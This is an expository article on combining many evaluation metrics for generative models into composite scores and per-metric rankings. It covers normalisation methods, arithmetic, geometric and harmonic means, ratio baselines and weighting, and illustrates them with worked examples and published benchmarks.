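# Comparing Generative Models on Many Metrics: Composite Scores, Per-Metric Rankings and Standard Errors

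## Models, datasets, metrics and runs: what has to be summarised

A generative model learns from a collection of examples and then produces new ones, such as images, text, protein structures, time series, or table rows that resemble real customer or patient records. This output is hard to judge because there is no correct answer to check it against, as there is for a temperature forecast. Researchers therefore measure several properties of the output separately. Each metric is a rule that turns a model's output on a dataset into one number, with either higher or lower values defined as better. Researchers also repeat the process on several datasets, and often more than once on each, because both learning and generation involve chance.

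That leaves too many numbers to choose a model from by eye, so somebody has to condense them, usually into a composite score or a set of rankings. Two people who start from identical measurements can end up recommending different models solely because they handled seemingly routine steps in the condensing differently.

### A table with four dimensions

Every number in the block is labelled by model, dataset, metric and run, where a run is one complete repetition of the evaluation. The symbol $x_{m,d,k,r}$ denotes the value of model $m$ on dataset $d$ under metric $k$ in run $r$. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) presents its results in this form for models that predict one column of a table. It uses 101 datasets and, instead of runs, five "folds", which are different splits of each dataset into training and test rows.

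Such tables grow quickly. In *CDMD*, a fairly ordinary paper, Ketata, Schambach and Günnemann (2026) compared ten generators of synthetic tables on seven datasets, with seven metrics and three runs, which makes 1,470 cells of results. Twenty-one of these are empty because one generator, GReaT, builds on a language model whose length limit rules out the News dataset. Such gaps are normal. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), an early effort to test language models on many metrics, reported results for 98 of its 112 pairs of scenario and metric.

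A missing result can distort a comparison without anyone noticing. On a quality score out of 100, GReaT averages 79.86 and TabDDPM averages 72.49, a difference of more than seven points. But TabDDPM's average includes a score of 38.59 on News, a dataset for which GReaT has no result. Over the six datasets where both have results, TabDDPM averages 78.14, and GReaT's lead falls to less than two points.

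Researchers also mean different things by a "run". *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (2026) trains each generator from scratch with five random seeds. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, draw three new sets of 100,000 images from each image generator. Only retraining shows how much the results depend on chance during training. The meaning of a standard error, the estimated uncertainty of an average, therefore depends on what the researchers repeated.

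No summary keeps models, datasets, metrics and runs all separate. Runs are usually combined first. Landsgesell and colleagues start by averaging the five folds, because scores from the same dataset resemble one another and counting them as independent would overstate the evidence. Papers then differ in whether they average over datasets before or after ranking the models. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark of vision models, averages each model's scores over the datasets of a task and then ranks the models on each metric. The main ranking in *ScoringBench* ranks the models within each dataset and then averages the ranks.

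When a complete table is summarised only by plain averages, the order of averaging doesn't affect the result, but when models are also ranked, the order of the steps can change which one wins. Suppose model X scores 0.90, 0.50 and 0.50 on three datasets and model Y scores 0.40, 0.60 and 0.60 (higher is better). Averaging the scores and then ranking the models puts X first, with 0.63 against 0.53. Ranking the models on each dataset and then averaging the ranks puts Y first, with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67, because Y scores higher on two of the three datasets. Both procedures are defensible, and a reader who sees only the final order cannot tell which one was used.

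### What the metrics measure

The best-known metrics for generators measure the distance between generated and real data, and the standard example is the Fréchet distance. The evaluator passes both sets of samples through a fixed neural network that turns each sample into a list of numbers, its features. The evaluator then describes each set by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the features spread and vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated, Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give a formula equivalent to

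$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\sqrt{\Sigma_g \Sigma_r}\big).$$

The squared term grows as the averages move apart, and the three trace terms (Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal) together grow as the spreads do. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and generated data have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Features from the image network Inception-v3 give the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), and features from a video network give the Fréchet video distance. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient Gaussian proxy for a distance between full distributions. A distance of zero means only that the means and covariances agree.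 For tables, evaluators more often compare the data column by column and then check whether the generated data preserve the correlations between columns.

A single distance also doesn't distinguish a generator that produces unrealistic samples from one that produces good samples of only a few kinds and leaves out the rest of the real data. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) noted this problem with FID in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* and proposed measuring density and coverage instead. Density measures how well generated samples fall among real ones, and coverage is the share of real samples with at least one generated sample in their neighbourhood. Several such pairs of metrics now exist, but none is very trustworthy. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, put them through simple artificial tests with known answers, and every one failed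 many of the tests. Vashist and colleagues constructed two visibly different pentagons of points that still get perfect scores, with precision, recall and coverage all equal to 1.00 and a Fréchet distance of 0.

Researchers usually measure the utility of synthetic data by training a predictive model on it and testing that model on real data. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2025), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation*, call this the most common way to evaluate synthetic tables, and warn that statistical resemblance is a poor guide to utility. The results in *Beyond Marginals* (2026) fit this warning. Three generators matched the distributions of individual columns about equally well, at 64–74%, but their utility ranged from 27% to 80% across generators and datasets.

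Privacy metrics measure how much the synthetic data reveal about the people in the training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Evaluators often report success as the probability that the attack gives a true member a higher score than a non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. These attacks take a lot of computation, so many evaluators use a simpler check of whether synthetic rows lie suspiciously close to training rows. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check can fail badly. In seven of nine set-ups with older generators, every synthetic dataset counted as private under the distance checks. Yet in most of the nine, attacks on unusual records reached 0.6 or more for a significant fraction of those records, and 0.8 for some.

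Task success is the natural metric when a model has a job to finish. *1GC-7RC* (2026), which gives AI agents seven research challenges on one graphics card, reports both the share of runs that end in a valid score and the score itself.

Preference metrics are based on choices between two outputs. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two games that different AI systems built for the same task and vote without knowing which system made which. A statistical model then converts the votes into each system's expected win rate against an average opponent. This win rate depends on which systems are in the comparison pool, so it can change when a competitor joins, even if the system has not changed. *RSI Arena* (2026) adjusts its ratings for style because people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Language models can also replace human voters. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026)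 cites evidence that strong models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, though they favour answers of certain lengths and in certain positions.

Metrics differ in which direction is better. Of the 20 generation metrics in *One Table, Many Queries* (2026), a benchmark for synthetic tables, some should be high, some should be low, and some should be close to a target value. One metric with a target measures how well a simple classifier can be trained to tell real rows from synthetic ones. Its ideal value is 0.5, because the classifier would do no better than chance if the generator were perfect. Using the distance from 0.5 instead turns it into a metric where lower is better.

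Stoian and colleagues think that no single metric, however well chosen, can stand in for all of these. The simplest evidence comes from an experiment in which Ketata and colleagues scored the real training data as if a generator had produced them. On quality, which combines fidelity (resemblance to real data, including coverage) with utility, the training data average 86.35 out of 100, higher than all ten generators. On the overall score, which adds privacy, they average 57.66, lower than all ten. These two averages imply a privacy score of about 0.3 out of 100. A generator that memorised its training rows and reproduced them would therefore score very well on quality but be useless to a hospital that wanted to share data safely.

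Image metrics can conflict in a subtler way, with no privacy involved. Lee and Kim discuss a case in which the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses more steps to generate each picture. The pictures score better on ImageReward, which rates individual images, but FID against a standard photo collection gets worse. A team that tuned the generator on FID alone would choose fewer steps and get worse pictures.

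### Composite scores and per-metric leaderboards

A composite score combines several metrics into one number. When computed per dataset, it summarises over the runs and metrics in the four-way table, so each model gets one number for each dataset. Ketata and colleagues compute their overall score this way, averaging the metrics within fidelity, utility and privacy, then averaging the three results. This summary suits someone who must pick the best overall generator for a particular sort of data. It presupposes agreement on how much a gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another.

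A per-metric leaderboard summarises results across runs and datasets and ranks the models separately on each metric, so the metrics don't have to be weighed against each other. It suits readers who care most about one property, such as a data protection officer who wants to know which generator leaks the least data. *TSGBench* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) publishes a ranking of time-series generators for each metric and another for each dataset.

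A composite score can hide a very poor result on one metric, and a leaderboard that averages over datasets can hide one on a single dataset. TabDDPM's quality score, for example, reaches 88.33 on the dataset Magic but falls to 38.59 on News. Its average over the seven datasets is 72.49, which is more than seven points away from its score on any of them. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* advises users to look at a range of leaderboards and tasks and then test the model themselves.

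### Three generators of synthetic tables

In a small invented example, three generators, A, B and C, produce synthetic versions of one real table. The evaluator measures distance to the real data, utility (the accuracy of a classifier trained on synthetic rows and tested on real ones), and the success of an attack that tests whether a record was in the generator's training data. Each value is an average over runs.

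| Generator | Distance to real data (lower is better) | Utility (higher is better) | Attack success (0.5 is chance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 4 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| C | 5 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

With only one dataset, the per-metric leaderboards follow directly.

| Place | Distance | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | C |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | C | C | A |

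Generator A's output closely resembles its training data, partly for the wrong reason. Real generators behave like this too. *When Tables Leak* (2025) tested several models that read real rows and then produce synthetic ones. Two that leaked significantly, Llama-3.3-70b and TabPFN-V2, generally had the best fidelity and utility.

Two models can be compared without weighing the metrics against each other if one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Vashist and colleagues scored image generators on six metrics, and SiT-XL/2 with a training method called REPA beat DiT-XL/2 at 250 steps on all six, with an FID of 1.03 against 1.92, for instance. Any composite of those metrics that improves whenever one of them improves must rank SiT-XL/2 with REPA higher. A single worse score rules out dominance. iMF-XL/2 beat Drifting-L on five metrics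 but did not dominate it, because its FID was worse, at 1.48 against 1.24. A comparison on FID alone would have favoured Drifting-L.

None of models A, B and C dominates another. A beats B and C on distance and utility but loses to both on attack success, and B compares with C in the same way. Without attack success, A would dominate both, so the choice of metrics can determine the best model before any scores are averaged. With attack success included, someone has to decide how much leakage matters relative to distance and utility. Moving from A to B worsens distance by 2 units and utility by 0.04, but lowers attack success by 0.30. Moving from B to C worsens distance by another unit and utility by 0.06, but lowers attack success by only 0.08.

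## Putting unlike metrics on one scale and choosing a mean

To give generators A, B and C a composite score, an evaluator has to combine distance, utility and attack success, which have different units and don't all improve in the same direction. The usual method is to normalise every metric to a common scale and then take a mean of the normalised values. The normalisation determines what change in one metric counts as equal to a given change in another. The type of mean determines compensation, which is how far a good value on one metric can make up for a bad value on another.

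Averaging metrics without normalising them can produce a misleading ranking. evaluma's *Ranking Models Across a Benchmark*, a tutorial for evaluation software, gives an invented example with two scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and one prediction error that can reach 100, where lower is better. The model with the largest error, 45, ranks first on the raw average because 45 is much larger than the other scores and a higher average counts as better. Once the tutorial reverses the error and puts all three metrics on a scale from 0 to 1, this model ranks last.

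### Formulas for a common scale

An evaluator can reverse a lower-is-better metric by changing its sign, which preserves the size of the differences between models, or by taking the reciprocal, which does not. If models A, B and C have distances of 2, 4 and 5, A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C. The reciprocals are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.20, which makes A's lead over B five times B's lead over C.

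Min-max scaling gives the best model in the comparison pool (the set of models being compared) a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. For a model with the value $x_m$ on some metric, the formulas are

$$s_m = \frac{x_m - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} \;\text{(higher is better)}, \qquad s_m = \frac{x_{\max} - x_m}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} \;\text{(lower is better)}.$$

*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) uses these formulas to rate how efficiently 39 organisations spend money on language models. If all organisations had the same value on a metric, the formula would divide by zero, so the index would give each of them 0.5. Min-max scaling assumes that the gap between the best and worst models matters equally on every metric. If three generators had utilities of 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902, the difference of 0.002 would count as much as the gap between their best and worst distances,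 however large.

A z-score measures how many standard deviations a model lies above or below the pool's average:

$$z_m = \frac{x_m - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x},$$

with the sign reversed if lower is better. Here $\bar{x}$ is the average over models and $\sigma_x$ is the spread between models, not the spread between runs of one model. The assumption is that one standard deviation is worth the same on every metric. A metric on which the models hardly differ again gets stretched until its differences look as large as everyone else's.

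Scaling between anchors replaces the pool's own values with two fixed reference values, $a_0$ for a score of 0 and $a_1$ for a score of 1:

$$s_m = \frac{x_m - a_0}{a_1 - a_0}.$$

The same formula also works when lower is better, because $a_1$ is then the smaller number. It assumes that improving from $a_0$ to $a_1$ is equally valuable on every metric.

A model can fall outside the anchors and score below 0 or above 1. Clipping replaces such scores with the nearest limit, $\min(1, \max(0, s_m))$. This stops one extreme value from dominating the composite, but changes beyond the limit no longer affect it. A model that already scores 0 on a metric can get worse on it without further lowering its composite, which mattered in the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest in predicting how cells respond to genetic changes.

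Apart from clipping, all of these formulas give a one-unit change in a metric the same weight everywhere on its scale. Taking the logarithm first makes a step from 1 to 10 count as much as a step from 100 to 1,000. Wong and colleagues do this for one metric whose raw values span roughly three orders of magnitude.

Putting metrics on a shared scale doesn't give their scores the same meaning. A utility score of 0.8 is as good as a privacy score of 0.8 only if the chosen scales make it so. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) says that normalisation alone does not make metrics fully comparable, so it treats its composite scores as descriptive summaries.

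### A weak competitor can change the winner

Min-max scaling over generators A, B and C gives A scores of 1 for distance, 1 for utility and 0 for attack success. In the same order, B scores 0.333, 0.600 and 0.789, and C scores 0, 0 and 1. The averages are 0.667 for A, 0.574 for B and 0.333 for C, so A ranks first.

Suppose we add a fourth generator, D, with a distance of 20, a utility of 0.70 and an attack success of 0.70. B and C both beat D on every metric, so nobody has a reason to choose D. But adding it changes the scores of B and C.

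| Generator | Min-max score, pool of A, B and C | Min-max score after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.574 | 0.826 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| D | – | 0.175 |

A falls from first place to third, behind B and C, although none of the three has changed. Including D widens the range of distance from 3 units to 18 and the range of utility from 0.10 to 0.20. The range of attack success stays at 0.38 because D's value lies between those of A and C. A's rescaled advantages in distance and utility therefore shrink, while its disadvantage in attack success stays the same.

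The same change can be expressed as a trade-off between distance and attack success. Before D was added, one unit of distance counted as much as 0.127 of attack success. Afterwards it counted as much as 0.021, although nobody had changed their mind about privacy.

Z-scores have the same problem because they depend on the pool's average and spread. With three generators, the average z-scores are 0.36 for A, 0.11 for B and −0.48 for C. With D included, B leads with 0.56, followed by C with 0.44 and A with 0.13.

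This matters because papers include different baselines. Adding one old, weak generator for completeness can change the order of the stronger models, and a researcher who wanted a particular model to win could look for a baseline that produced that result.

### Fixed anchors and what they cost

With fixed anchors, the metric values that score 0 and 1, each generator's score depends only on its own results. For example, a distance of 10 could score 0 and a distance of 0 could score 1. Utility could run from 0.50, the accuracy of random guessing between two equally common classes, to 0.92, the accuracy of a classifier trained on real data. Attack success could run from 1.0 to 0.5, which is chance.

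| Generator | Distance score | Utility score | Attack score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.651 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.752 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.725 |

B wins whether or not D is included. D's distance of 20 gives a score of −1, and its average is 0.025. Clipping the distance score at 0 raises that average to 0.359.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the anchors, and the choice can determine which model wins. The anchor of 10 for distance is the least natural of the six, since distance has no obvious worst value. If the scale ran from 100 to 0 instead, all three generators would score at least 0.95 on distance, and their differences on it would barely affect the composite score. C would then win with 0.875, against 0.872 for B and 0.711 for A. Readers can at least see this choice and object to it. With min-max scaling, the anchors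 depend on which models happen to be in the pool.

Many benchmarks scale scores against a naive baseline, so a model's score also depends on how well the baseline does. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns about this when forecast errors are divided by those of a simple method. If the simple method is extremely accurate on one series, the division greatly exaggerates every other model's error on that series.

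Anchors also become less useful as models improve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined programs that learn to play Atari games. Researchers usually scale these scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Two of the programs scored above 50 on the game James Bond. In an average over the comparison's 55 games, a single score of 50 adds about 0.91, almost as much as playing every game at human level. The human score was a sensible target when programs played worse than people, but it later became a poor guide to how much a further gain was worth.

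One remedy in Agarwal and colleagues' paper is the optimality gap, the average amount by which a program falls short of a score of 1, which represents human level. Gains beyond that level don't count, as with clipping at the top. This measure suits a project whose goal is human-level play on every game, but it can't distinguish between two programs that have both reached that goal.

### How much a good score can make up for a bad one

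An arithmetic mean allows full compensation, since a gain of 0.1 on one metric cancels a loss of 0.1 on another, however high or low the two scores are. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes this mean as the default in prominent collections of language tasks such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU. It calculates that a developer who trains specially for the test must, to reach first place, gain a total equal to the gap in the average times the number of datasets. On ten datasets, a gap of 2 points requires 20 points in total, and all 20 can come from one dataset.

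Other means allow less compensation. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, arranges them in a single family, the power means. For $n$ positive scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ where higher is better,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean and $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean, which is $n$ divided by the sum of the reciprocals $1/s_i$. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of the scores. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The lower $p$ is, the less a high score can make up for a low one. If all scores are equal, every mean in the family equals that score.

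The table below shows the means of the anchored scores. The last column shows the median, or middle score, which does not belong to this family of means.

| Generator | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.651 | 0.534 | 0.411 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| B | 0.752 | 0.744 | 0.735 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| C | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.675 | 0.500 | 0.714 |

A's deficit against B grows from 0.10 under the arithmetic mean to 0.32 under the harmonic mean because A has one very low score. A's attack score is 0.20 and its distance score is 0.80. The same small improvement in either score raises the arithmetic mean equally, but improving the attack score raises the geometric mean 4 times as much as improving the distance score, and the harmonic mean 16 times as much. Under the minimum, A could raise its composite only by reducing leakage. The minimum also fails to reflect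 declines in higher scores, so B's utility score could drop from 0.86 to 0.60 without changing the result.

With three metrics, the median is a poor choice. It ties A with B for first place because A's leakage doesn't affect its middle score, and they would still tie if A leaked every record in its training data.

A composite that uses the harmonic mean depends heavily on how well each model's lowest score was measured. *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) uses the harmonic mean to combine seven scores for each of 42 small models that answer questions about images. One score is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps through up to three rounds of pressure to change them. Gemma-3-4B scores only 0.011 on this. The arithmetic mean of its seven scores is about 0.375, but the harmonic mean is 0.065, the lowest of all the models.

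Park and Kim then tried a narrower definition, under which a model fails only if it adopts a specific false answer that the questioner suggests. Redefining this one metric out of seven raised Gemma-3-4B's score on it from 0.01 to 0.88, which would raise the model's harmonic mean more than fivefold, to about 0.34. They regard 0.88 as an upper bound, because the test ends when a model first changes its answer, often before it has seen the false suggestion.

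Their reason for preferring the harmonic mean is also rather weak. They argue that it adds the most to what accuracy already shows because, of the three means they compared, it correlates least with plain accuracy (0.79, against 0.87 for the arithmetic mean). But adding noise to a score would also lower its correlation with accuracy. Their argument about weaknesses is better, since a model that gives in to any pressure may be unusable however well it counts objects.

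A score of zero causes a more serious problem. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which combines results for AI agents with a geometric mean, notes that any zero makes its index zero. Min-max scaling always produces such zeros, because it gives the worst model on each metric a 0. In the pool of A, B and C, generator A has a zero for attack success and C has zeros for distance and utility, so both have a geometric mean of 0. B ranks first with 0.54, although A ranked first under the arithmetic mean. A geometric mean of min-max scores gives 0 to every model that comes last on any metric, no matter how small the gap. Z-scores can't be used in a geometric mean, because some of them are negative.

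Evaluators often avoid the problem by replacing zeros with a small number, but then the result depends on that number. Fourati applies the power means to ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains, taken from a 2025 proposal for defining artificial general intelligence. GPT-5 gets 58% under the arithmetic mean, 16% under the geometric mean and 0% under the harmonic mean. These scores differ largely because GPT-5 has a zero for storing long-term memories. The geometric mean is above 0% only because Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With ten domains and a single zero, a replacement value a thousand times smaller would halve it.

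GPT-4 has four perfect scores and one zero for general knowledge, so its arithmetic mean is 80%. Its geometric mean is 6.3% if the zero is replaced with one millionth, and would be 25% with one thousandth. The difference between these two geometric means comes entirely from the choice of replacement value, not from GPT-4's performance.

Fourati proposes averaging the power means from $p = -1$ to $p = 1$, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. This avoids having to pick one mean, but the result still depends on the replacement value. Fourati supports the proposal by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test, much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because one reasoning test can't establish the right average over ten domains.

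No mean represents a strict requirement very well. If a hospital can't release data above a certain level of leakage, a pass-or-fail threshold on attack success is clearer than a mean with any value of $p$.

### Leaving out the extremes

The median and the interquartile mean limit the influence of a few unusual results, which can dominate an ordinary mean over many datasets or runs. To compute the interquartile mean, Agarwal and colleagues pool a program's normalised scores from every game and run, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and take the arithmetic mean of the rest. For the scores 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 50, this leaves 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which have a mean of 0.65, compared with 6.74 for all eight scores.

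The median is even less sensitive to extreme values, but it uses less of the data. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a program can score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. Its interquartile mean would fall sharply. The interquartile mean also varies less than the median between sets of runs, which is useful when researchers can do only a few runs.

Another invented example in evaluma's tutorial, with five models and eight datasets, shows how much these averages can disagree. Model A scores about 0.95 on three datasets and about 0.42 on the other five. Model B scores about 0.15 on the same three and about 0.82 on the rest. The tutorial computes a trimmed mean, which drops the two lowest and two highest dataset scores and averages the middle four.

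| Model in the tutorial | Mean (place) | Trimmed mean (place) | Median (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.618 (2nd) | 0.552 (5th) | 0.429 (5th) |
| B | 0.567 (5th) | 0.645 (2nd) | 0.807 (1st) |
| C | 0.715 (1st) | 0.714 (1st) | 0.713 (2nd) |

Model C, which scores about 0.71 everywhere, hardly changes. Model B is the best of the five if its three failures are flukes, but the worst if they reflect work it will have to do. Those three datasets make up more than a third of the benchmark, although the tutorial describes them as outliers. B would be a bad choice for someone whose data resemble them.

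This is also why trimming suits repeated measurements of one property much better than a set of unlike metrics. Over eight metrics, an interquartile mean would drop each model's two worst results. If privacy was one of them, a generator could copy its training data without being penalized.

### Ratios and the geometric mean

Evaluators often divide a model's result by that of one baseline instead of scaling each metric between two anchors. This removes the units, but the arithmetic mean of such ratios has a serious flaw, which Fleming and Wallace described for computer benchmarks in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986).

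Suppose model X has errors of 10 and 40 on two datasets, and model Y has an error of 20 on both. With X as the baseline, Y's ratios are 20/10 = 2 and 20/40 = 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so Y looks 25% worse than X. If Y is the baseline instead, X's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% worse than Y. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, gives a more extreme example in which each of two computers appears to be 5.05 times as fast as the other.

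The geometric mean of the ratios is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5} = 1$ with either baseline, so X and Y tie. This always works because the geometric mean of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{b_i}\right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left(\prod_i x_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i b_i\right)^{1/n}}.$$

The baseline values $b_i$ appear only in the denominator on the right, which is the same for every model. Changing the baseline therefore multiplies every model's score by the same factor and does not affect the ranking. For this reason, Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for normalised results.

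*fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, follows this advice. It divides each model's error on a task by the error of a simple seasonal forecast, takes the geometric mean of these ratios, and subtracts it from 1 to get a skill score. Chronos-2 has a skill score of 47.3% for probabilistic forecasts, so its errors are 47.3% lower than the baseline's by this mean. The benchmark clips every ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and *fev-bench* notes that the ranking is independent of the baseline only if no ratio reaches these limits.

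The arithmetic mean of relative changes is still used. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which proposes a method for optimising skills for language models, reports an average improvement of 36.1% over a baseline across 19 combinations of model and benchmark. It acknowledges that a combination with a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change. A rise from 2 points to 4 adds as much to this average as a rise from 40 to 80.

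Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, made the main objection to Fleming and Wallace. Smith wrote that the geometric mean gives consistent results but is "consistently wrong", because it doesn't correspond to anything a user experiences. The total time a computer takes to finish the work is what matters. Smith used an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, in which two programs make up 60% and 40% of the workload.

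| Processor | Time, program 1 (60%) | Time, program 2 (40%) | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the fastest by the geometric mean but takes the longest to do the work. Smith's solution was to add the times first and divide by a baseline afterwards, if at all. For speeds, such as operations per second, the equivalent is the harmonic mean, which equals total operations divided by total time when every program involves the same number of operations.

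Smith is right whenever the values have a meaningful total. In the example, model X's errors total 50 and model Y's total 40, so Y is better if both errors are in euros and the user pays their sum. But a Fréchet distance, a classifier's accuracy and an attack's success rate have no meaningful total, so Smith's solution can't be used for most composites of generative metrics.

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) offers a rule for settling this disagreement. It recommends the geometric mean if equal percentage changes matter equally. If equal absolute changes in some quantity matter equally, it recommends the arithmetic mean when the measured values are proportional to that quantity, and the harmonic mean when they are inversely proportional to it. For example, two programs in a standard computer benchmark take 503 and 113 seconds on one machine, but nobody thinks the longer one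 is 4.5 times as important, so Nematallah recommends the geometric mean there. For successive parts of one program, total time matters, so the arithmetic mean of their times is appropriate.

Nematallah also distinguishes two uses of a mean that people tend to confuse. One is estimating a typical value from repeated runs, where the right mean depends on how the results are distributed. The other is combining results from different benchmarks into a score for comparing systems, where the right mean depends on which improvements matter. Results that follow a particular distribution are therefore not a reason to use the corresponding mean as a score.

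Comparing values of a metric by percentage or ratio makes sense only if zero means that none of the measured quantity is present. Attack success is 0.90 for model A and 0.60 for model B, a ratio of 1.5. But chance is 0.5, so A's excess over chance (0.40) is four times B's (0.10). Taking ratios of the raw values would make A's leakage look far milder than it is.

Compared with the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean gives bad results more weight when higher scores are better, but less weight when the metric is an error, because the bad results are then the large values. Model X's errors of 10 and 40, for example, have an arithmetic mean of 25 but a geometric mean of 20. An error of zero on one dataset would give a model a perfect geometric mean, however bad its other errors were. An evaluator who wants to keep good results from offsetting bad ones should therefore convert errors to higher-is-better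 scores before choosing a mean with a low $p$.

### When the choice of mean changes the ranking

*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) is the best-known attempt to show that the choice of mean affects language model rankings, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Shavrina and Malykh recalculated several leaderboards from May 2021 with geometric and harmonic means. The human baseline rose from 16th place to first on GLUE, and from third to first on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, where it overtook the language model DeBERTa. The rankings did not change on two multilingual leaderboards, XTREME and XGLUE.

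The paper's own results suggest that humans took first place on SuperGLUE because the set of tasks changed, and that the change of mean had little to do with it. SuperGLUE's official averages, 90.3 for DeBERTa and 89.8 for humans, match the first eight columns of results in the paper. The new means also include two diagnostic sets, on which humans do clearly better. On all ten columns, humans lead under the arithmetic mean too, by 89.4 to 88.3. On the official eight, DeBERTa leads even under the harmonic mean, by 89.5 to 88.3. The GLUE result has a similar weakness, since DeBERTa leads under the harmonic mean by 89.3 to 84.3 on the eight scores that the paper prints for both.

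Several papers from 2026 found that the choice of mean made little difference to their rankings. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how 26 language models handle long texts, uses a harmonic mean of three scores. Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. The scores can still change a lot. For example, a model with 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper misprints this as 50.6). In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting language models on moral questions, replacing the harmonic mean with an arithmetic one raised one strategy's score from 0.224 to 0.392, but no strategy moved by more than one place.

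*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses the geometric mean over seven benchmarks, even though energy has a meaningful total, so that benchmarks with long answers don't dominate and the number of questions in each one doesn't affect the ranking. Ranking by total energy gives almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.985 to 0.995, where 1 means identical rankings.

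Individual models can change rank substantially even when two rankings are highly correlated. Park and Kim's rankings under the various means all had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.94 with their harmonic ranking, yet some models moved by up to ten places between the arithmetic and harmonic versions. A shift that large would matter to anyone choosing one of those models.

Different means rank models similarly when the models that do well on one metric also do well on the others, as often happens with language tasks. This is less likely with synthetic data, because higher quality can come with lower privacy. In an extreme case, the real training data that Ketata and colleagues scored had a privacy score close to 0 but an overall score of 57.66 under the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the same three averages would be about 13 at most.

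## Weights: why equal weighting is a choice, and how weights are set

The composite scores computed so far for generators A, B and C gave distance, utility and attack success one third of the total each, and nobody had to argue for those thirds. Writing the composite as a weighted mean makes them visible:

$$S_m = \sum_{k} w_k\, s_{m,k}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Here $s_{m,k}$ is the normalised score of model $m$ on metric $k$, and $w_k$ is the metric's nominal weight, the number that appears in the formula. A plain average of $K$ metrics sets every weight to $1/K$.

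People who rank countries and universities have argued about such weights for much longer than people who rank generative models. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a widely used guide from that field, points out that equal weighting is still a form of weighting. It implies that all the variables are worth the same, and it can hide a lack of evidence or agreement about what they are worth.

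### Testing the argument for equal weights

The usual argument for equal weights is that nothing favours one metric over another, so an evaluator should treat the metrics alike, and equal weights do this.

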